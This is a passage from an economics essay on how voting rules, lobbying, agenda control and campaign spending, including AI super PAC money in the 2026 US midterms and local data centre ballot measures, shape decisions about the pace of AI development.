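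The 100-credit limit affects how small a minority can win. In the AP-NORC poll, 8% call AI's pace too slow and 64% call it too fast, so the 8% would have to cast eight times as many votes each to match the majority. If the majority cast one vote each, each minority voter would need eight votes, which use 64 credits. If the majority averaged two, each would need 16 votes, or 256 credits, so the minority could not win however much it cared. The 35% who don't think AI is too fast could still beat that majority with fewer than four votes each.

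### Collusion, false identities and mistaken beliefs

Each extra vote costs more than the last, so a group pays less if it splits the purchase among several people. One person pays $10,000 for 100 votes, but ten people who buy ten votes each pay $1,000 in total, and a hundred people who buy one each pay $100. An organiser could recruit friends to buy votes on the group's behalf, or register under several invented names.

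Weyl estimates how many conspirators such a scheme would need in an electorate the size of California's. If nobody suspected anything, three to seven of the people with the most at stake might be enough. But each member would be tempted to leave the buying to the others, which could raise the number needed to nearly 100 when one side is well ahead. If the public expected a conspiracy, people would buy more votes themselves, and Weyl thinks it would then take roughly a thousand conspirators to do serious harm. A cheat acting alone would need one or two dozen false identities if nobody expected fraud, and hundreds of thousands if people did.

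A thousand people could plausibly coordinate their votes on the pace of AI development. The largest AI companies each employ thousands of people, many of whom own shares, and the people who fear AI most already belong to organised groups. An identity check at registration would stop most false names, but it couldn't prevent colleagues from agreeing on how to vote.

Older methods are even more fragile. Under the Vickrey–Clarke–Groves mechanism, people state what an outcome is worth to them, and anyone whose statement changes the result pays for the loss this causes to others. The person at 12 would pay $16 for moving the pace from 2 to 4. But if two of the slower people each claimed the move would cost them $1,000, the slower pace would win and neither would pay anything, because either claim alone would have been enough to block the move.

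Like mean willingness to pay, quadratic voting gives extra weight to confident people, including those who are wrong. Weyl replies that a person with good evidence that a system is dangerous can buy more votes than a person with a vague suspicion. He constructs an example in which quadratic voting combines people's information correctly and an ordinary vote doesn't. This helps only if more confident people are also more accurate, and nobody has shown that this is true of predictions about AI.

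People can also be wrong about how much their votes matter. Weyl models this as random variation in the number of votes people buy for the same stake. When neither side is ahead and values follow a bell curve, an ordinary vote loses about 10% of the value at stake. By his formula, quadratic voting loses more than that when the standard deviation of the errors exceeds about three-quarters of their average. Errors that large seem possible on a subject as unfamiliar as AI, although quadratic voting could tolerate much larger ones if values were more skewed.

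**People who have no vote.** A rule can add up only the values of those who take part. If moving the pace from 2 to 4 also cost people abroad $30, the total for everyone would fall to −$10, but the five voters would still choose 4 under quadratic voting. An ordinary vote would have picked 2, the better of the two for everyone combined, but only by luck, since it doesn't count people abroad either. Voters who care about people abroad or future generations can spend money or credits on their behalf, though spending credits this way leaves them fewer votes for their own concerns.

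### Trials in Colorado and California

In 2019, Democrats in the Colorado House of Representatives used quadratic voting to decide which bills to fund. The Colorado Sun (2019) reports that more than 100 bills, costing over $120 million in total, were competing for $40 million. The year before, each member had cast 15 votes for 15 bills, which produced what Representative Chris Hansen called a "big blob" of bills with similar totals.

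According to BloombergQuint's *A New Way of Voting That Makes Zealotry Expensive*, 41 lawmakers each received 100 tokens to divide among 107 bills. None spent all 100 on one bill. A bill on equal pay for women came first by a wide margin, and Hansen said there was a clear gap between the favourites and the rest.

Party leaders still had a large role in setting the budget after the vote, and they funded some bills that had ranked low. Two of the session's most important proposals, on sports betting and tax refunds, received few votes. Hansen thought his colleagues had realised that these would go ahead anyway and had saved their tokens. The formula v = pu/2 predicts this, because p is close to zero when the result is certain. So a low total doesn't prove that people care little. If a slowdown of AI looked certain to pass, its supporters might spend their credits elsewhere.

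Colorado's Senate Democrats asked members to rank the bills instead, partly because they worried about computer faults. Senator Rachel Zenzinger thought ranking was simpler and produced a similar outcome. The House members voted in secret, and in January 2024 a judge ruled that this broke the state's open meetings law (The Colorado Sun, 2024). Lawmakers can keep using quadratic voting if they publish their votes. Publishing a legislature's votes on AI would let citizens hold members to account, but it would also let a company or party leader check that members had voted as they promised.

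Ordinary people can manage quadratic voting too. Quarfoot, von Kohorn and colleagues (2017), in *Quadratic voting in the wild*, gave registered US voters 100 credits to spend on ten proposals, such as a higher minimum wage and a ban on abortion. They compared 1,048 people who used quadratic voting with 1,095 who used a standard seven-point scale, and asked a third group of 1,055 to use both.

| | Ordinary scale | Quadratic voting |
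|---|---|---|
| Completed the survey | 68% | 65% |
| Average time spent voting | 102 seconds | 132 seconds |
| Average number of revisions | 1 | 5 |
| Average rating of the experience, out of 10 | 8.5 | 7.9 |

Among people who used both methods, 13% gave extreme answers to at least eight of the ten proposals on the ordinary scale, but only 7% cast strong votes on that many with credits. Fewer people than expected cast no votes on a proposal. Quarfoot and colleagues suspect that some used up leftover credits on issues they didn't care about. This could matter for AI, which most voters rank low. If millions of people with no real view each used leftover credits to cast one vote, they could outweigh a smaller group that had saved its credits for the issue.

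Neither trial shows whether quadratic voting leads to better decisions than an ordinary vote. Casella and Sanchez (2017), in *Democracy and Intensity of Preferences*, come closest to testing this. In May 2016, they asked 647 Californians about four propositions, on bilingual education, immigration, teachers' tenure and public bonds. Each person first said how they would vote and divided 100 points among the propositions according to their importance. Casella and Sanchez used these points to measure what was at stake.

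About half of the sample then used a simplified form of quadratic voting. Each person could cast four votes with a weight of 1 each, three with a weight of 1.2, two with a weight of 1.5 or one with a weight of 2, so concentrating votes reduced their total weight. Quadratic voting gave the same result as a majority vote on all four propositions. The immigration proposition failed by 136 to 130 in the majority vote and by 124.6 to 124.4 in the quadratic vote.

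One electorate is weak evidence of how a rule performs in general, so Casella and Sanchez drew 10,000 random electorates from their data and repeated the votes. A minority won at least one proposition in about 30% of them. On a scale where random decisions score zero and perfect ones score 100%, quadratic voting averaged 98% and majority voting 94%, a difference that could have been due to chance. When the simulations used people's actual choices, 36% of those in which a minority won ended with lower total welfare than under majority rule. One reason may be that 40% of people put everything on a single proposition, when in theory only 24% should have.

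The gain was small partly because majority voting already did well on these four propositions. It could be larger for the pace of AI, where a few people may have far more at stake than everyone else. Everyone in the survey had the same 100 points, so its measure of welfare couldn't reflect such large differences in stakes.

Other trials have been local. *Quadratic Voting in New York City*, from RadicalxChange, a foundation that promotes the method, describes a pilot on public spending in Harlem and calls it secure and practical. A 2025 progress report in CORDIS, the European Union's research database, describes a project that plans its own pilots and lists collusion among the remaining risks. No published trial seems to have used quadratic voting on AI policy.

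### Storable votes

A simpler rule gives everyone a stock of votes to use across several decisions, and each extra vote on a decision uses up only one from the stock. Someone who doesn't care about one decision can save a vote for another. *An Experimental Study of Storable Votes*, by Casella, Gelman and Palfrey, tested this rule in a laboratory. The participants didn't follow the best strategy exactly, but they generally cast more votes when they cared more, and the results were almost as efficient as theory predicted.

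Casella and Sanchez recommend that large elections give each person one regular vote on every proposal and a single bonus vote to add on any one proposal. Suppose three of five people mildly favour a faster pace of AI development and two strongly oppose it. If the three use their bonus votes on other proposals and the two use theirs on this one, the slower pace wins four votes to three.

The other half of the Californian sample used quadratic voting. In simulations based on their choices and on models of how people use the votes, quadratic voting captured 85% of the possible gain over random decisions, compared with 71% for majority voting in the same half. When Casella and Sanchez combined the two halves, quadratic voting captured 97%, the rule used by the first half 94%, and majority voting 89%. As before, these differences could have been due to chance.

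A bonus vote can at most double a person's influence, so a minority of less than a third can never win. In the AP-NORC poll, the 35% who call AI's pace about right or too slow could narrowly defeat the 64%, by 70 votes to 64 per hundred people, if they all used their bonus votes on this question and nobody in the majority did. The 8% who want a faster pace would have no chance. Storable votes are therefore less sensitive than quadratic voting to a few people with enormous stakes, and less open to abuse by them.

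### Turnout as a measure of intensity

People who care more about the outcome are more likely to vote, so ordinary elections already give strength of preference some weight. *Majority Rule and Utilitarian Welfare*, a draft paper by Krishna and Morgan (2012), shows that under certain conditions this is enough to make majority rule utilitarian.

In Krishna and Morgan's model, a person votes if the burden of going to the polls is less than what winning is worth to them multiplied by the chance that their vote decides the result. If that burden is spread evenly across a range, a group that cares twice as much has roughly twice the turnout. Each side's expected number of votes is then roughly proportional to its size multiplied by how much its members care on average. Suppose 64% of people want a slower pace and 35% don't, and that the second group cares twice as much. If turnout is 10% in the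 first group and 20% in the second, the minority wins by 7 votes to 6.4 for every hundred citizens. In Krishna and Morgan's own example, a group of 10% defeats the other 90% because its members care more than nine times as much.

The result depends on very low turnout. As the electorate grows, the chance of casting the deciding vote falls, and in the model the share of people who vote falls towards zero. Real turnout is far higher, which suggests that many people vote from duty or habit. Weyl gives this as a reason to doubt that ordinary elections measure strength of preference well.

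The model also assumes that the cost of voting is unrelated to what people want or how much they care. Seriously ill patients, who may gain the most from faster AI, could find it hardest to get to the polls. A question about AI would probably share a ballot with other contests. Someone who had come to vote for a governor could answer it with no extra effort, so turnout would reflect how much people cared about the governor's race. The published version, *Majority Rule and Utilitarian Welfare* (Krishna and Morgan, 2015), covers a wider range of electorates and confirms that, under its conditions, the result holds with probability one in large elections. It also shows that majority rule can miss the utilitarian choice when those conditions fail.

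### Majorities other than half

We could also keep one vote per person and change the share of votes that a proposal needs. Let b be how much the average opponent of the proposal cares compared with the average supporter. If a share s of people support it, their total gain exceeds the opponents' total loss when s > (1 − s)b, which means

s > b/(1 + b).

Schmitz and Tröger (2006), in *Garbled Elections*, show that this is the best threshold. It is one half if both sides care equally, two-thirds if opponents care twice as much as supporters, and one-third if they care half as much. The threshold is another way to express the break-even intensity ratio.

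There is weak evidence that cautious people care at least as much as others, which would support a threshold of half or less for slowing AI down and half or more for speeding it up. But someone would have to choose the threshold before the vote, and each side would argue for one that suited it.

Ledyard and Palfrey (2002), in *The approximation of efficient public good mechanisms by simple voting schemes*, prove that in a large population a referendum with the right threshold produces nearly as much total welfare as any of a broad class of more complicated efficient rules. In a large group, how strongly the average supporter and the average opponent feel is predictable, so counting votes is almost as good as asking everyone what the project is worth to them. Ledyard and Palfrey (1990), in *Voting and Lottery Drafts as Efficient Public Goods Mechanisms*, had found a similar result for a simpler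 model in which people place either a high or a low value on the project.

Schmitz and Tröger find that the same approach does worst when most people are hardly affected and a few are affected as much as possible. Suppose 9,900 people each gain or lose $1 from a change in pace, 101 people each gain or lose $10,000, and everyone is equally likely to be on either side. The 101 people determine which option is worth more, but the other 9,900 usually determine which option wins the vote. The better option would win only about 53% of the time.

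They find that the best threshold avoids this problem in large electorates if the average person's value is clearly above or below zero and there is a known limit on how much any one person can gain or lose. A modest slowdown may well meet the first condition. The second is doubtful for AI, since some people would refuse to accept a risk of extinction for any amount of money.

In a single vote where people's values are independent and no money changes hands, Schmitz and Tröger also prove that no rule under which people vote honestly can do better on average than the best threshold. To do better, a rule has to make people give something up, such as money, time or votes on other issues. However, *The (sub-)optimality of the majority rule* (Schmitz and Tröger, 2011) shows that other rules can be better for everyone when people's values are correlated. Values are probably correlated for AI, because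 the same news changes many people's minds at once.

When voting is voluntary, a higher threshold has a larger effect than it seems. Under a two-thirds rule, the side that wants change needs twice as many votes as its opponents. Each opponent's vote is also more likely to be decisive, so more of them turn out. Krishna and Morgan calculate that these two effects multiply, so the opponents' interests count four times as much as the supporters'. A two-thirds rule for slowing AI down would therefore strongly protect today's pace. Grüner and Tröger (2018), in *Linear voting rules*, find that the best rule for voluntary voting weights votes differently depending on which side they support, and keeps a default option if the weighted total is too low.

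### A quadratic vote on the pace of AI

A country that wanted to try quadratic voting on the pace of AI could start with an advisory ballot. Credits would be safer than money, since they would stop a few investors from buying the result. Each registered voter would get 100 credits to spend on about ten national questions. The AI question should compare today's policy with one specific alternative, such as a one-year delay for the most powerful new models, because people who say AI is "too fast" disagree about how much to slow it down. Citizens would vote in secret so that nobody could prove to a buyer how they had voted.

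Everyone should also have one ordinary vote on each question. Casella and Sanchez found that adding regular votes improved quadratic voting in their data, because people concentrated their votes more than is optimal in theory. Officials could publish the ordinary count beside the quadratic one to show whether counting strength of preference had changed the result.

The weakest point of this design is that the result on AI depends on which other questions are on the ballot. Suppose a nurse has a stake of 3 in a slower pace of AI development and 4 in health care. If no other question on the ballot matters to her, she buys six votes on AI and eight on health care. Then officials add a question about the cost of living, where her stake is 12. She now buys 9.2 votes on the cost of living, 3.1 on health care and 2.3 on AI, although she cares about AI as much as before. An investor who cares only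 about a faster pace buys ten votes for it on either ballot. Two such nurses would outvote the investor by 12 to 10 on the first ballot and lose by 4.6 to 10 on the second. Most people rank AI well below the cost of living, so whoever wrote the ballot could decide the pace of AI by choosing what else to ask.

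## Organised interests and scattered risks in the politics of AI speed

Companies choose the pace of AI development within any limits imposed by elected politicians, who hear from donors and lobbyists as well as voters. No country decides the pace by a quadratic or ordinary vote. Strength of preference already counts, because people who care a lot can spend money, campaign, or vote on that issue alone. But how much a group spends also depends on how rich its members are and how many of them share the benefit.

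### How five companies can beat a million people

The economist Mancur Olson explained the second of these effects in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965). Suppose moving one step faster would earn five AI companies $10 million each and cost a million other people $100 each. The step would fail the money test, because the companies would gain $50 million in total and everyone else would lose $100 million. It would also lose a vote by a million to five, but it could still become policy.

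Suppose every $1 million of lobbying raises a side's chance of success by 20 percentage points. A single company with $10 million at stake would spend the money, because the extra 20 points are worth $2 million to it. If one of the million people gave $10 to the campaign against the step, she would raise its chance of success by 0.0002 percentage points, which is worth a fiftieth of a cent to her. If all million gave $10, they would raise $10 million to protect $100 million. But each of them does better by keeping the $10 and letting the others pay, which economists call free riding.

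The companies are also tempted to free-ride, but there are only five of them, so one company's gain can cover the whole cost, and each can see which of the others haven't paid.

If the step earned each company $30 million, the total gain would be $150 million and it would pass the money test. In both cases, the companies would lobby for the step and the million people would not lobby against it. So a lobbying campaign's success doesn't show whether the gains are larger than the losses.

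In *Regulating AI*, a short paper on the politics of new technologies, Callander (2025) draws on Olson to argue that we should predict policy less from opinion polls and more from the weight of the interest groups on each side.

The political scientist James Q. Wilson sorted policies by whether a few people or many people bear the costs and receive the benefits.

| | A few people bear the costs | Many people bear the costs |
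|---|---|---|
| **A few people benefit** | Interest-group politics: two organised sides fight | Client politics: the beneficiaries usually win, with little public attention |
| **Many people benefit** | Entrepreneurial politics: someone has to rouse the public | Majoritarian politics: parties and public opinion decide |

Quicker permits for AI companies would be client politics if the costs to other people were small and widely spread. Compulsory safety tests are closer to entrepreneurial politics, because a handful of companies would pay for them while everyone would get a slightly lower risk of catastrophe. A law of that kind needs a politician who is willing to build a career on it, and companies that oppose it have a reason to make that career a short one. Stan (2026), in *What AI companies want for their midterm millions*, describes super PACs with AI industry backing that set out to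 block state AI rules and punish the lawmakers who pushed them. (A super PAC is a committee that can raise and spend unlimited sums on elections, as long as it doesn't coordinate with candidates.)

### How elections reward strong preferences

The median voter theorem assumes that people always vote for the party closer to them on the issue. Real voters also have other reasons to prefer a party, and party leaders can only partly observe those reasons. In *probabilistic voting* models, a party therefore knows how likely each person is to vote for it, but not whether they will.

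Grossman and Helpman (1994), in *Electoral Competition and Special Interest Politics*, use a model of this type. If neither party has a built-in advantage, the chance that informed voter i chooses party A over party B is

1/2 + f × [u(i, pA) − u(i, pB)].

Here u(i, p) is how well off voter i would be at pace p, and f is how strongly voters respond to a difference between the parties. Party A's expected vote is the sum of each voter's chance of voting for it, so the party does best by choosing the pace with the highest total u. This is the efficient pace if we measure u in money, and the utilitarian choice if we measure it in wellbeing.

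We can see why from the five people with ideal paces of 1, 2, 2, 3 and 12. Suppose each dollar of benefit raises someone's chance of voting for a party by one percentage point. If one party moves from a pace of 2 to a pace of 4 while its rival stays at 2, it loses 16 points among the three slower people and gains 36 from the person at 12, for a net gain of 20 points, or 0.2 votes. Both parties would end up at the mean, 4, although a referendum would choose the median, 2.

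This works only for moderate differences in intensity. At one percentage point per dollar, a shareholder who stood to gain $5,000 would be certain to vote for the faster party after the first $50, and the other $4,950 would have no effect on the vote. Extreme valuations, which can pull the mean far from the median, therefore have little influence on elections of this kind. Parties also favour groups with many undecided voters, since they gain nothing by pleasing people who would have voted for them anyway.

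Seth Hill's book *Frustrated Majorities* (2022) develops the argument of his article on costly political action, that politicians who want only to win votes will sometimes side with an intense minority. Suppose 64% of people want slower AI development and 35% don't, as in the AP-NORC poll, and that the issue would change the votes of 5% of the majority and 15% of the minority. For every hundred people, a candidate would win 3.2 votes by siding with the majority and 5.25 by siding with the minority. A government that goes against most people's wishes on AI may therefore be trying to win votes rather than serving donors.

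### What campaign money adds

Grossman and Helpman also include uninformed voters, whom advertising can sway, and a lobby that offers each party a donation tied to its policies. Suppose a party would lose 10,000 informed voters by promising faster AI development, and $50 of advertising wins one uninformed voter. The lobby then has to give the party at least $500,000 to make up for the lost votes. It will do so if the policy is worth more than that to the lobby's members, after allowing for the chance that the party can't carry it out.

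If there is one lobby and it pays no more than it has to, each party chooses the pace that maximises

q × L(p) + [(1 − s)f / (sh)] × W(p).

L(p) is the total welfare of the lobby's members, and W(p) is the average welfare of informed voters. q is the chance that the party's platform becomes policy, s is the share of voters who are uninformed, and h measures how easily advertising sways them. The lobby gets more of what it wants when more voters are uninformed, when advertising works better and when the party is likely to win, and less when informed voters respond strongly to policy.

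Grossman and Helpman consider a polluting industry that donates to political parties. The best tax for the average voter equals the damage done by one more unit of output. If the industry ties its donations to the tax rate, both parties promise a lower tax than that, and may even promise a subsidy. An AI company that exposes other people to risk could win lenient treatment in the same way.

Suppose the person at 12 is the only one of the five with a lobby, and that it makes her interests count k extra times. With squared losses, the parties would choose a pace of

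p = (20 + 12k)/(5 + k).

Without the lobby, k is zero and the parties choose the mean pace of 4. Any lobbying moves policy away from that mean. The pace rises to 5.3 when k is 1 and to 8 when k is 5.

The answer changes if the parties would otherwise follow the median voter and choose 2. A lobby that raised the pace to 5 would reduce the total loss from $102 to $87, but raising it to 8 would increase the loss to $162. In the reverse example, where the ideals are 12, 11, 11, 10 and 1, the median is 11 and the mean is 9, so even a small increase in pace from lobbying would add to the total loss.

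Lobbying can therefore correct a majority vote only if the people whose strong preferences get no extra weight in the vote are also organised. The survey evidence weakly suggests that a majority vote would slow AI by less than the efficient amount. If so, lobbying for speed makes the result worse, while lobbying for caution improves it until development becomes slower than is efficient.

In Grossman and Helpman's model, lobbying does no harm if every voter belongs to exactly one lobby and the informed voters are typical of the electorate. The lobbies' efforts then balance, and both parties choose what is best for voters as a whole, however easily advertising sways them. For this to apply to the pace of AI, translators, patients and people who fear extinction would each need a lobby as well organised as the shareholders' lobby. Olson's argument gives reason to doubt that such lobbies would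 form.

Lobbies may also have less influence than their budgets suggest. Grossman and Helpman's *Protection For Sale* (1992) models a government that weighs donations against voters' total welfare when it sets trade policy. Goldberg and Maggi's *Protection for Sale: An Empirical Investigation* (1997) tests the model on US trade barriers in 1983 and estimates that the government gave welfare 50 to 88 times as much weight as donations. In the model, a dollar of benefit to an organised industry therefore counted only 1% to 2% more than a dollar of benefit to anyone else. That extra weight would let the person at 12 raise the pace only from 4 to about 4.03. But trade barriers in 1983 are weak evidence about AI, where the sums at stake are far larger and the public knows less about the costs.

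### The case for trusting political competition

Some economists, including Gary Becker, think that competition between pressure groups makes politics more efficient than Olson's argument suggests. Becker argued in 1983 that when a policy costs its losers more than its winners gain, the losers have more reason to fight it than the winners have to defend it. In the five-company example, other people lose $2 for every $1 that the companies gain. Even if the companies were powerful enough to get $50 million from the public, a direct payment would cost the public half as much as the faster pace. Becker expected competition to favour cheaper methods of this kind.

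Grossman and Helpman give a reason to doubt Becker's argument. They show that lobbies may prefer help through trade policy even when the government could transfer the same income more efficiently. The argument also requires the losers to organise opposition, which is harder for a million strangers than for five companies.

Donald Wittman argued in 1989 that democracies produce efficient results for much the same reasons that markets do. Voters don't have to study every policy themselves, because a politician's opponents have a reason to expose a bad deal with a donor. Voters can also discount claims from people with an obvious interest in the outcome.

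Both arguments work better for harms that people can see. A voter will notice if her electricity bill doubles, and a rival candidate can promise to bring it down. But she won't notice if the yearly risk of an AI catastrophe doubles from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 500, and experts may disagree about whether it has. If the catastrophe happens, it may be too late to vote anyone out.

### Why spending doesn't measure intensity

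Political spending reflects donors' wealth as well as how much they care, so, like willingness to pay, it gives the rich more weight. Stan (2026) reports in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* that the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz each gave $25 million to Leading the Future, the largest network of AI super PACs. Measured as a share of wealth, someone with $2 billion who gives $25 million sacrifices as much as a household with $100,000 that gives $1,250, but the larger gift buys 20,000 times as much advertising.

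Companies also spend money to get ahead of each other. Callander warns that the first firms in a new industry can lobby for technical standards that suit their own products and hold back later rivals. A company that does this gains at its competitors' expense, so its spending is weak evidence of the value of a faster pace to society.

The same problem affects money on the cautious side. Public First, a rival network that wants stronger safeguards, has significant backing from Anthropic. Sledge (2026) reports in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* that Dario Amodei gave Public First $1 million, and that Anthropic gave millions to a related nonprofit on condition that the money not go towards elections. We can't use sums like these to estimate how much the 64% of Americans who call AI's pace too fast would pay to slow it, because most of them have probably never given anything to either network.

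### Regulators racing a growing industry

Governments don't yet know what rules AI needs, and Callander thinks they will learn mainly by watching people use it. In his account, the industry grows and gains political power as they learn. By the time governments know which rules to impose, the industry may be strong enough to block them.

Callander lists four sources of an industry's political power: the number of voters who work in the industry or supply it, how sympathetic the public is, how much money the industry has, and where its supporters live. An industry can be rich but lack the other three. His cautionary example is cryptocurrency, whose largest firms used their enormous market value to become the top political contributors in the 2024 US elections.

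In Callander's account, regulators' learning and the industry's political power both depend on the industry's growth, so slower development delays both. Suppose regulators will understand the harms once the industry is worth $5 trillion, but the industry will be too powerful to regulate once it is worth $4 trillion. However slowly it grows, it will become too powerful before regulators understand the harms. A slowdown helps only if regulators can use the extra time to learn in other ways, such as testing existing models in a laboratory. Callander thinks such methods are useful but limited.

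Callander's remedies are meant to keep wealth from turning into political power. A legislature could give responsibility for AI to an independent agency early on, preferably a new one, which he thinks the industry would find harder to capture. Rules that make it hard for the legislature to overturn the agency's decisions, such as the filibuster in the US Senate, would later give it some protection. A government could also keep the richest parts of the industry separate from the parts with the most jobs and public goodwill. He also hopes the industry will be politically divided, because rival companies would then reveal what they know about the technology as they lobbied against each other.

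Callander's argument supports acting early, but early rules are more likely to be wrong. An agency strongly protected from the legislature would also be hard to correct if it set too slow a pace.

### Who sets the pace when there is no law

The outcome of a vote depends partly on which proposal politicians put forward and what happens if it fails. Thomas Romer and Howard Rosenthal showed in 1978 how much power this gives whoever controls the agenda. Suppose the median voter wants a pace of 5, and the companies' pace of 10 will continue unless a law passes. The median voter prefers anything between 0 and 10 to the companies' pace. A committee chair who wants 9 can therefore propose 9, allow no amendments, and win.

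If the pace without a law were 6, the chair could not get a pace above 6. The worse the default is for voters, the more they will accept to escape it. A chair who was happy with 10 could get it by refusing to hold a vote.

The companies' pace is still the default in the United States. *The strongest AI bills yet*, published by the news site Transformer in December 2026, describes three major proposals in Congress that would let the government block dangerous models, none of which is law. A bill must pass both houses and usually needs 60 of the 100 senators to end debate, and the president can veto it. A senator who held the 60th vote and wanted a pace of 9 would reject any law that set the pace below 8, even if the national median were 5.

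State laws can set a different default, which helps explain why companies fight over them. Leading the Future wants light regulation and a single set of national rules that overrides state laws. If Congress replaced state laws with only weak federal rules, the companies' pace would again be the default across the country.

A company can also slow down without a law requiring it. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Dario Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, until January, to improve security and alignment. It also paused the general release of new frontier models until it had better filters against misuse. Voters had no say in either decision, and they would have had none in a decision to speed up.

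The effect of one company's delay may be small. Forecasters at the AI Futures Project estimated that Anthropic's delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days. Anthropic was continuing its smaller-scale research, and the delay did not bind its competitors.

When several companies choose separately, the most advanced AI improves at roughly the pace of the fastest company. If the leaders of five equally capable companies want paces of 3, 4, 5, 6 and 10, the result is about 10, although the median is 5 and the mean is 5.6. The leader who chooses 10 may be less worried about the risk, or more willing to take it. In Jones's calculations, the highest extinction risk people would accept for 10% growth ranged from 1.9% to 35%. If people at the two ends of that range ran rival companies, the bolder one could expose everyone to a risk that almost nobody else would take.

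*The Economics of p(doom)*, by Jakub Growiec and Klaus Prettner, compares a world of competing companies with one in which a planner decides for everyone. If nobody could reduce the risk of extinction to zero, the planner might choose not to develop transformative AI at all, though this result can fail if people's wellbeing could rise without limit as they got richer. Without a planner, companies that want to keep humans in charge may have to hand more decisions to AI, because competitors that do so will be faster and cheaper. Even a cautious leader may therefore choose a pace that nobody would have picked for the industry as a whole.

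### Campaign money in the 2026 midterms

The US elections of November 2026 were the first large test of how well AI money works in politics. AI super PACs spent $79 million across 68 House and Senate seats, according to *A crypto and AI money guide to election night* (White, 2026). *Here's how the candidates backed by AI super PACs fared* (Sataua, 2026) notes that they spent most of it before November. Reports on the election also give a figure of $250 million, but that includes $170.5 million from cryptocurrency groups.

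The most expensive AI contest was the June Democratic primary in New York's 12th District. Candidate Alex Bores had co-written the state's RAISE Act, which regulates AI. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against him, and Public First spent about $15 million to support him. Estimates of the total range from $21.3 million in Sledge's analysis of campaign records to $27 million in Rogelberg (2026), *Anthropic and OpenAI waged a $27 million proxy war*.

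Bores finished second to Micah Lasher, who had also campaigned on AI safety. In his victory speech, Lasher rejected both companies and promised to regulate them. The cautious network outspent its rival by almost two to one and lost. The industry's network defeated Bores, but the winner also supported regulation. Leading the Future may still have gained something if politicians elsewhere decided that an AI law wasn't worth an $8 million campaign against them. That effect would be hard to measure because it would consist of bills that nobody introduced.

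The two networks spent $50.7 million on primaries. By late October, only 5% of their direct spending had gone to contested races in the general election. Leading the Future spent about $10 million on the general election, mostly in safe seats. This is roughly what Grossman and Helpman's model predicts for donors who want influence over policy, since a lobby gives more to a party that is likely to be able to enact what it wants. White similarly describes donations to safe candidates as a way to buy or reward loyalty. Of the 171 contests with crypto or AI money, she counts 105 whose outcome was never really in question.

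Safe seats also make a group's record look better than it is. *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) reports that the crypto network Fairshake won all 74 races in which its candidate was a clear or likely favourite, but only 10 of the 18 competitive ones. An AI group could advertise a similar success rate without having changed the result of any race.

The industry's spending did badly in competitive races. Its largest bet on a competitive general election was in South Carolina, where Leading the Future's affiliates spent $4.8 million on the Republican Senate candidate, Darline Graham. She lost to Annie Andrews, a Democrat who called her "Data Center Darline". Rouhandeh (2026), in *These are the candidates attracting the most AI money in the midterms*, suggests that the industry backed Graham because it was desperate to keep allies, not because she was an outstanding champion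 of AI. The nickname is the kind of exposure that Wittman expected from political rivals.

White (2026), in *Crypto and AI’s $250 million election goes sideways*, reports that the side with crypto and AI money had lost nine of the twelve competitive races with a result by the morning after the election. Groups that wanted stricter rules had mixed results too. Public First's network spent $960,000 on an Alabama Republican in his primary, and he lost in November. It also spent $600,000 against a Republican congressman in Colorado, who lost his seat.

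These defeats don't prove that voters were punishing the AI industry. *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (Chow, 2026) reports that Democrats won control of Congress, and Stan notes that most Republicans with money from either AI network lost, but many of them would probably have lost without it. The industry's own reaction is better evidence that donors were disappointed with the results. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said in October that AI money in politics clearly wasn't working.

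The spending was also only 0.04% of the $200 billion that Anthropic's shareholders alone would lose if a slower pace cut a tenth off a $2 trillion valuation. Companies may spend so little because they doubt that donations work, or because each hopes the others will pay. Those who want speed may also already have most of what they want, since without a federal law they only need Congress to do nothing.

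### Why data centres organise voters better than extinction

On the same day, local voters showed that people without much money could organise against AI projects. Mills reports that opponents of data centres won 40 ballot contests, with voters approving 27 measures that restricted data centres or expressed opposition to them and rejecting 13 that would have helped developers build. Wins on both kinds of measure suggest that the opponents' success didn't depend on which side the default favoured.

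They also won across party lines. Nathaniel Persily, a law professor at Stanford, said that Democrats and Republicans differed little in places that restricted data centres. Members of Congress are much more divided by party. Newsweek scored their records from 1, for sceptics, to 5, for boosters, and Rouhandeh reports that on data centres Republicans averaged 3.64 and Democrats 1.97. Republican politicians may be further from their voters on this issue than the party's polling on AI in general suggests.

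A data centre is much easier to organise against than a small risk of extinction. Its neighbours know where it will be, which company wants to build it and which officials can refuse a permit. They worry about their electricity bills and water, and they can talk to each other at a council meeting.

One person also makes more difference in a small place. If N people vote and each is equally likely to choose either side, one vote has a roughly 0.8/√N chance of deciding the result. That is about 1.5% in a town with 3,000 voters and 0.0065% in a country with 150 million. A household that would lose $400 a year from a data centre therefore gains about $5.80, on average, by voting against it. In a national vote, the household would need about $89,000 a year at stake to gain as much. Few votes are that evenly balanced, but the same reasoning applies to attending a meeting or knocking on doors.

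This comparison assumes that people care only about themselves. Someone who also cares about strangers has more reason to act on a national or global risk, because success would protect many more people. That may be why opposition to advanced AI relies on committed activists and large donors, while opposition to data centres can draw on almost anyone who lives nearby.

Each country is tempted to let the others slow AI development, just as it is tempted to let them spend on safety. A town that keeps out a data centre doesn't have this problem, because it gets all the benefit of lower noise and water use.

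The local victories may not slow AI much. A company that one town turns away can build in another, or offer residents enough money to accept the data centre. The 41 contests also took place where feelings were already strong enough to put a measure on the ballot, so they don't show how a typical town would vote. If enough places refused, computing power would become scarcer and more expensive, and AI would advance more slowly. But the size of that slowdown would depend on local complaints about water and electricity, which would apply equally to a data centre used for medical research and one used to train a dangerous model.

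Politicians began reacting before the election. Andrew Mamo, who advises Democratic campaigns, noted that the governors of Texas and Pennsylvania had both grown more sceptical of data centres as the election approached. He took this as a sign of public resistance, though he hadn't seen their private polls. The Republican governor lost and the Democrat won. In Cygnal's post-election poll, which had put AI last among voters' reasons, respondents were also asked which industries Democrats should crack down on. They named AI companies and data centres alongside health insurers and drug companies.

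## Paying the majority to accept faster development

A majority that wants slower AI development might accept a faster pace if the people who gain from it shared their gains. The five people with ideal paces of 1, 2, 2, 3 and 12 chose a pace of 2 by majority vote. Moving to a pace of 4 is worth $36 to the person whose ideal is 12. It costs $8 to the person whose ideal is 1 and $4 to each of the two people whose ideal is 2, and it leaves the person whose ideal is 3 indifferent. Any total payment from $16 to $36 can therefore leave nobody worse off, as long as it covers each person's loss. If the person at 12 pays the others $9, $5, $5 and $1, each of them gains $1 overall and so prefers the faster pace, and she is still $16 better off.

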